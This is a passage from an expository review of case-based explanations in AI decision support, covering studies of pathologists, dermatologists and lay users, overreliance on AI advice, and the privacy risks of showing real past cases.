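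The researchers also withheld the output until each clinician's next shift so that it could not influence the child's care. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study could not measure reliance or accuracy. Laboratory experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice to see whether they follow it, but doing so in the care of sick infants would be indefensible.

The doctors also knew things that the system didn't. Walsh and colleagues mention the number of free beds, how far away the family lived and how reliable the parents were. They also cite a study that linked dehydration in infants with dirty fingernails in mothers, a detail doctors seldom write down. A doctor may know these things for the child she is treating but not for the child in the past case, as with Mark's medication and Tom's.

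### Studies with eleven users and with two

Two other projects in the survey by Gates and Leake tested pictures of the similarities between cases. Lamy and colleagues (2019) displayed how a breast cancer patient resembled and differed from similar past patients. Eleven users chose a treatment from this display and stated how confident they were in it. Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2004) worked on tablet formulation, or deciding what to put in a pill besides the drug. They showed two experts a picture comparing a new problem with the retrieved case, and asked how similar the problem and the case were and how confident the experts were in the solution.

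Studies of this size can find faults. If a confusing display would trouble a share $p$ of all users, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants will have trouble with it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a fault that troubles 30% of users, the chance is 98% with 11 participants and 51% with two.

Such studies are much worse at showing that a system has no serious faults. Even if all 11 users had managed without difficulty, a fault could still trouble up to 24% of users (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With two experts, the limit is 78%. Two experts may also have very different opinions, as the bronchiolitis specialists did.

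### Letting pathologists steer the search

Doctors who work with images can also search for past cases without asking for a prediction. A pathologist submits an image of a tissue sample, and the system returns similar images from earlier patients with their diagnoses. These searches show what professionals do with past cases when they can choose them, although they aren't case-based explanations in the strict sense, because the system suggests no diagnosis for the cases to support.

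Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, developed such a system, called SMILY, with three pathologists. A neural network turns each picture into 128 numbers, and SMILY retrieves the pictures with the most similar numbers. The pathologists wanted to control which similarities counted, since a picture can match in some striking way that has no bearing on the diagnosis. SMILY gives them three tools:

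- They can crop the picture to the part that interests them and search for that.
- They can mark useful results, and SMILY searches for pictures close to the average of those.
- They can move a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands.

The slider works by changing the query. If $q$ is the list of numbers for the picture and $v_c$ is the direction in which feature $c$ increases, the new query is

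$$q'=q+\lambda v_c$$

where the slider sets $\lambda$. To find $v_c$, a simple classifier learns to separate pictures with the feature from pictures without it. Twenty labelled pictures were enough to get close to the direction found with all the available labels.

Twelve other pathologists, with 1 to 20 years of experience after their training, then assessed six prostate samples each. They used SMILY for three samples and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for the other three. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

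| | Ordinary list | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the pictures for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would keep using it | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. Neither accuracy (p = 0.55) nor the pathologists' certainty about their diagnoses (p = 0.7) differed significantly.

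Cai and colleagues describe this as an increase in trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is more than such a small study can establish. Participants made only 36 diagnoses with each system. If about two thirds of those were right, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. They also chose samples that pathologists had already disagreed about, so the answers treated as correct are themselves uncertain. Both systems supplied pictures of similar cases, so the study can't show whether such pictures are better than none.

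The pathologists used past cases differently from most lay people. When they were unsure, they wanted to see the closest matches from several diagnoses so they wouldn't overlook one. One always wanted to know "what else could this look like?" Lay users gave lower ratings to explanations that included a drinker from the opposite class, but pathologists routinely consider similar cases with different diagnoses. The bronchiolitis doctors had also found opposite cases useful when they thought a recommendation was wrong.

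They also questioned poor matches. One said a retrieved picture looked nothing like the sample and was a reason to doubt the system. Others wondered whether an unexpected result meant they had missed something, so they cropped out whatever might have misled the search and tried again. Mark cannot test Tom's case this way.

But steering the search creates a risk that a fixed explanation doesn't have. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more pictures with the diagnosis they suspected. This reassurance can be circular, because gland fusion helps to distinguish grade 3 prostate cancer from grade 4, so someone who suspects grade 4 and asks for more fused glands will probably get more pictures of grade 4. It is as if Mark changed his 10 units to 14, found more drinkers who were over the limit, and concluded that he must be over it too. One pathologist worried about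 this kind of influence. Cai and colleagues found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but they recommend warning users when a refinement adds evidence for a diagnosis they weren't considering.

### Similar pictures against probabilities in dermatology

A much larger study compared similar pictures with other kinds of help. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. They diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven possibilities, some malignant and some benign. Each batch had 28 pictures, four from each class. Participants diagnosed each picture first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

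| Support | Accuracy | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for each diagnosis | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Network's probability that the lesion was malignant | no improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar pictures with known diagnoses | no improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | improved | 4.5 seconds |

The similar pictures took more than three times as long to use as the probabilities and did not improve accuracy. Participants also looked closely at fewer of them as the study went on, so medical training evidently doesn't make people willing to keep studying explanations that don't help them. Many of the lay people who had to predict which students would drop out also spent little time on explanations.

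The pictures were at a disadvantage because of how the system chose them. It always showed the four closest matches from each of the seven diagnoses, so participants had up to 28 small pictures to compare and no indication of which diagnosis was most likely. If 15 of the 16 past lesions most like the new one were melanomas, that would be a strong hint, but participants couldn't see it because the system showed four pictures from every diagnosis.

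The probabilities, by contrast, usually favoured the correct class. Averaged over the seven classes, the network recognised 77.7% of the lesions in its test set. Every class was equally common in the batches, so participants could have scored about 77% by accepting the network's first choice each time. Their improvement therefore isn't evidence that they understood the cases better.

The study shows that this picture search was less helpful than a good classifier's answer. It doesn't test whether past cases improve a prediction that users can already see. A test of that would give one group the probabilities alone and another the probabilities with similar pictures, and would include some wrong predictions. Tschandl and colleagues think another form of picture search might help, and mention the tools that Cai and colleagues gave pathologists. Those pathologists had 90 minutes for six difficult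 samples and could direct the search, which may be why they were willing to spend longer on it.

### How much experience protects people

The dermatology study included both beginners and people with more than ten years' experience. The least experienced participants changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the network's probabilities, and the most experienced changed 15%. Less experienced participants also tended to gain more, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Both results concern the probabilities, not the similar pictures.

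How much the advice helped experts depended on their confidence, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from how quickly people answered. The advice raised experts' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure but barely changed it (−0.7 points) when they were confident, because they were usually right already. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

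To test the effect of bad advice, the researchers changed some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The 155 people in this part of the study had gained a median of 9.5 percentage points from the genuine probabilities, but lost a median of 6.3 points with the altered ones. Professionals at every level of experience overrelied on the bad advice, although the most experienced group had only 14 people.

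Similar pictures might have helped the experts notice the altered diagnoses, since a dermatologist can see when a past lesion looks nothing like the new one. But the pictures might also have made things worse. Matching photographs did so for the experts in the bird experiment by Morrison and others, perhaps because experts could see a resemblance that novices missed.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore a classifier's advice or not ask for it. The same rule could apply to past cases. Pathologists already look for similar pictures in textbooks and online when they are unsure, and a system that showed past cases only on request would not slow down the diagnoses they can make at a glance. This would work less well for beginners, who are more often confident and wrong, and so may not ask for a past case when they most need one.

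## When past cases are a poor basis for a decision

A doctor who asks for a past case only when she is unsure still depends on how the system picks it. Many systems pick a case whose outcome matches their prediction. Prakken, writing about the Dutch office that decides whether people are fit to drive, describes case-based methods as justifying a decision by pointing to similar past cases with the same outcome.

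### An agreeing case every time

Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of drinkers and always shows a past case with the outcome it predicts. If its case base has 40 people who were over the limit and 45 who were under it, it can find such a case for either prediction. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a prediction is right, given that an agreeing case has appeared:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{case})=\frac{P(\text{case}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{case}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})+P(\text{case}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}=\frac{1\times0.8}{1\times0.8+1\times0.2}=0.8$$

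The probability that the prediction is right stays at 80% after Mark sees the case, because the system also shows an agreeing case with every wrong prediction. He has no reason to feel surer just because the system found someone like Tom.

The user may still learn something from the details of the case. A poor match is a warning if it is the best supporting case the system can find. But a larger case base makes it easier to find a close match in either class, so a close match becomes less informative.

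The outcomes of all the nearest neighbours are more useful, because the system can't leave out those that contradict its prediction. The table uses invented likelihoods for the same classifier, which is 80% accurate.

| What Mark sees | Chance of this if the prediction is right | Chance of this if it is wrong | Probability that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreeing case, which always appears | 100% | 100% | 80% |
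| 9 of the 10 nearest neighbours agree | 30% | 5% | 96% |
| 6 of the 10 nearest neighbours agree | 8% | 16% | 67% |

A majority of six out of ten should make Mark less confident than he was, because here a majority that narrow is twice as likely when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. If the system showed only Tom, Mark would see the same thing whether the prediction was right or wrong. Designers can estimate the real likelihoods by running the classifier on cases with known outcomes that were not in its training data.

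*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a display that shows up to five photographs from the predicted class, along with a confidence score, which is the percentage of the 20 nearest neighbours that belong to that class. A user could therefore see five photographs that all support the prediction next to a confidence score of only 25%.

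### Gaps, errors and old records

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a case, even if none in the case base closely resembles the query. Two genders, three builds, four kinds of meal, five bands for the amount drunk and five for duration make 600 combinations, of which the 127 Dublin records could cover at most about a fifth. A small woman who has drunk 13 units on an empty stomach might be shown a much larger woman who drank 9 units after lunch. The simplest remedy is to set a minimum similarity, below which the system reports that it has no comparable case. People with unusual features would get this message most often, but a bad comparison would not help them either.

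Errors in the records do more harm when the system searches only for cases that agree with its prediction. Suppose 20 stored cases closely resemble Mark's, and all 20 drinkers were really under the limit, but each record has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of them is recorded as over the limit is 64%. If the classifier wrongly predicts that Mark is over the limit, a search for an agreeing case will skip the correct records and return any faulty one. Showing him all 20 outcomes would reveal that this record is an exception.

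Cases chosen for their influence on the model, rather than their similarity to the new case, can also be a poor basis for a decision. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that a few peculiar training records strongly influenced predictions for most possible inputs. Many of these records were mislabelled and lay on the border between classes.

A record can also accurately describe a biased decision, which then serves as a precedent for similar decisions, as with the unnecessary hospital admissions. If a bank's staff used to refuse people from one neighbourhood too readily, disclosing that nine of the ten most similar past applicants were also refused would only make the next refusal look more justified. Changing the display can't fix this, because the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to store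 repayments separately from its own decisions, and perhaps lend to some people it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay.

Cases also go out of date. If the law lowered the alcohol limit from 36 to 25, Liam's reading of 34 would put him over it, but a case base that stored only his class would still list him as "under". Storing the reading as well makes this easy to correct. Changes in medical practice are harder to correct for, because nobody can know how an earlier patient would have done under a newer treatment.

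Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a partial remedy in a diagnostic system for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that have no internet connection. The system runs a language model on a laptop, and clinicians can save its assessments, with or without corrections, for reuse with similar patients. It labels each saved assessment with its date and origin, and flags those older than a certain threshold. The labels also address the risk that a clinician who saves the model's answer unchanged will mistake it for a second opinion when it appears again with the next patient. Walusimbi and colleagues warn that an unlabelled assessment "invites a clinician to read corroboration into repetition".

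### Similarities that people can't see or use

A classifier may treat two cases as similar when people would not. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They trained one neural network that told butterflies from moths with 97.5% accuracy and another that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 97.3% accuracy. Online participants without medical training then classified the images after seeing one labelled example from each class, but not the network's prediction.

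| How the researchers chose the examples | Correct on butterflies and moths | Correct on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by the classifier's own similarity | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest by a similarity also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

On the insect photographs, the neighbours chosen by the very accurate classifier were worse than random ones. A network trained only to classify need not preserve what people notice, so it can place photographs that look quite different close together.

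To correct this, Liu and colleagues asked people which of two images looked more like a third, and collected 4,000 answers for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained a network to classify the images and match these judgements at the same time. For each answer, the penalty during training was

$$\max\big(d(r,x^{+})-d(r,x^{-})+1,\;0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images inside the network, $r$ is the reference image, $x^{+}$ is the one people chose and $x^{-}$ is the other. The penalty disappears once the chosen image is closer to the reference by at least 1.

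In direct comparisons, however, people thought the new network's same-class neighbour was the closer match only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray difference was not significant. So the large gain in accuracy probably came more from choosing a better example from the other class.

Training a separate network to find similar cases would be simpler, but Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification, because the prediction and the supporting case would come from different measures of similarity. Even when both come from the same measure, a similar case can make a mistake harder to spot, as it did for the bird-watchers.

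When each case has many features, people may be unable to judge similarity at all. Olsson and colleagues used past cases to explain a classifier of faults in steel plates, with 27 features per case. If each feature of a past case had a 90% chance of matching the new case, independently of the others, all 27 would match only 6% of the time. An engineer looking at five similar past cases would have 135 values to check. The tables of examples in their paper show only two of the 27 features.

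*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people overrely less on AI when an explanation is easier to check. A system could therefore start by showing the features that matter most to the prediction and let users open the rest, though users would then have to trust its ranking of the features.

Even a well-matched case doesn't show what caused the outcome. Liam resembled Mark except that Liam had eaten lunch and was under the limit. Mark might conclude that he should eat something before driving home. But Liam's food slowed the absorption of alcohol he had yet to drink, while eating now would do little about the alcohol already in Mark's blood. The record includes what Liam ate, but not when he ate it, or whether the food made a difference. Liam could have been under the limit for a reason nobody recorded. Anyone who wants to know how to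 change an outcome needs an account of the mechanism or an experiment. A designer can at least add a sentence on what the comparison does not establish.

### The privacy cost of real records

Showing a user a real past case reveals something about the person in that case. Shokri and colleagues studied how much an attacker could learn from a system that explains its predictions with influential training records. Random queries soon returned only the same few records, so the researchers wrote a program that looked for queries on which the known records had little influence. It recovered almost the entire training set when the data had many features, and a substantial part when the data was simpler. People from minorities, whom a sparse case base also serves worst, were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

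Removing names isn't enough to make medical images anonymous, since researchers have re-identified patients from brain scans and chest X-rays. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021) tried several ways of disguising photographs of eyes, some of which had glaucoma. They then used one neural network to identify the patient and another to detect the disease. The F1 score in the table is 1 if the second network finds every eye with glaucoma and flags no healthy eyes.

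| Image | Patient identified | Glaucoma detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 0.88 |
| Slightly blurred | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Heavily blurred | 19.4% | 0.33 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 0.33 |
| Identity replaced with that of another patient with the same diagnosis | 1.8% | 0.76 |

Heavy blurring removed most signs of the disease, which were the reason for showing the images, and still left nearly a fifth of the patients identifiable. Replacing each patient's identity with another patient's worked better, but it exposed the substitute patient, whom the network recognised in 78% of those images.

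*Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (Montenegro and Cardoso, 2023) describes a network that instead replaces the patient's identity with an invented one. The network separates an image into features of the person, features of the disease and everything else, and changes only the first set. On chest X-rays, this reduced recognition of the patient from 77% to 11%, while accuracy in detecting fluid around the lungs fell only from 82% to 78%. But neural networks judged the images in both studies. Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that a disguised image can keep its diagnosis and still lose details that a doctor would want to compare.

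Designers can also invent the whole case. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) describes generating artificial chest X-rays for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their images. It cautions that the artificial images must not be too similar to the real ones. This requirement limits their value, because an invented patient has no outcome and the X-ray is evidence only to the extent that it reflects real patients.

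Invented cases, such as counterfactuals, can leak information too. One popular method of generating counterfactuals starts from the nearest real record with a different prediction and copies its values into the query until the prediction changes. An attacker who collects many of these counterfactuals can check whether unusually many lie close to a particular person's details, which suggests that the person was in the training data. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* that such attacks can succeed without any access to the model. Limiting the number of queries per user is therefore not enough if users share their explanations.

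Another approach is to publish a profile only in a form that at least $k$ people share, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that this usually protected sensitive details better but greatly reduced the validity of the explanations, and some attacks still worked.

It is safer not to collect identifying details in the first place. Walusimbi and colleagues describe a system that stores symptoms, their duration, sex and an age band, with no field for a name or date of birth. The system checks free text for identifying information before saving the text. This suits common illnesses, but someone with a rare combination of symptoms might still be recognisable. Where a comparison needs exact details, asking people for permission is probably the best option.

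### Showing the system's record on similar cases

If an agreeing case doesn't show whether a prediction is right, the system can report how well it has done on similar cases. Olsson and colleagues call this local accuracy. The system finds the $k$ past cases most similar to the query, classifies each of them and compares the results with the known outcomes:

$$A_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}C(x_i)$$

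where $C(x_i)$ is 1 if the system classifies case $x_i$ correctly and 0 if not. In one of their examples, the classifier gave a steel fault a 73.4% probability of belonging to the predicted class. But it had classified only one of the ten most similar past faults correctly, and this prediction was wrong too.

That example shows the method at its best. Overall, the classifier was right about 70% of the time, so someone who assumed a 70% chance for every prediction would have had a mean squared error of about 0.21. Using local accuracy instead reduced the error to 0.166, which is useful but far from a reliable warning. Ten cases are a small sample, and if the system classified six of them correctly, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The past cases must also be ones that the classifier did not learn from, since a model that has memorised its training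 data will get all of it right.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people nearly always noticed a wrong prediction when they could see that the system had misclassified both neighbours. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found that seeing an image's nearest neighbours helped people predict whether a classifier would label it correctly, though it may also have influenced their own view of what the image showed. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) used similar past cases to help analysts process a black-box model's alerts. Analysts at a major Dutch bank thought the system useful and easy to use, but that doesn't establish that they caught more fraud.

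### Showing a case for each possible outcome

Users tend to rate explanations with a counterexample lower, but may make better decisions with one. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to accept or reject a classifier's bird identifications, about half of which were wrong. One group saw five photographs of the predicted species, and the other saw one photograph of each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely.

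| | Five cases from the predicted class | One case from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct decisions in the study | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Seeing the alternatives made people more suspicious, but it also helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. They accepted right predictions 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when shown photographs of one species, and 29 points more often when shown five.

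However, the classifier was normally right 88.6% of the time, not half the time. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, they would decide correctly 83% of the time with the predicted species alone and 76% with all five. Showing the alternatives would improve their overall accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time.

Overall accuracy treats accepting a wrong prediction and rejecting a right one as equally bad, but often one is worse. At the classifier's normal accuracy, seeing the alternatives would make people reject about three more right predictions for each extra wrong one they caught. That is a bad tradeoff for a bird-watcher, but a good one when acting on a wrong prediction does much more harm than ignoring a right one. For example, if the system told Mark he was fit to drive, he could kill someone by believing it when it was wrong, but would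 only have to pay for a taxi if he doubted it when it was right.

### Withholding the recommendation

Users can't simply accept a prediction they haven't seen. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system's prediction was wrong for half the houses. People saw the prediction with the evidence for it, the same evidence without the prediction, or the evidence for and against all three price ranges without the prediction. The evidence consisted of features such as the age of the house, not past sales.

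| | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three price ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction reduced overreliance, but people rejected many more right answers unless they also saw the evidence for every option. Seeing all the evidence took them no longer. It didn't help when the evidence was misleading. All the evidence for one house favoured "medium", so everyone chose that, but the house belonged in the high range.

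The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing this remedy with past cases, since participants saw an example from each class but no prediction. Even with the best examples, they classified only 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 97.3% for the network. Permanently withholding such an accurate prediction would be a mistake if users are much less accurate than the classifier.

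Showing users the classifier's advice after they have made their own decision is a reasonable compromise. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this order reduced overreliance, but also studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were. This order best suits people who can form a sensible opinion on their own.

For Mark, the system could first ask whether he thinks he is over the limit, and then show him the most similar drinker on each side of the limit. It would then give its prediction, along with how often it had been right about people like him. He may not want to read all that outside a pub at midnight. If the system can add only one line to Tom's case, the best choice is probably its accuracy on similar drinkers, because that bears most directly on whether to believe the prediction.
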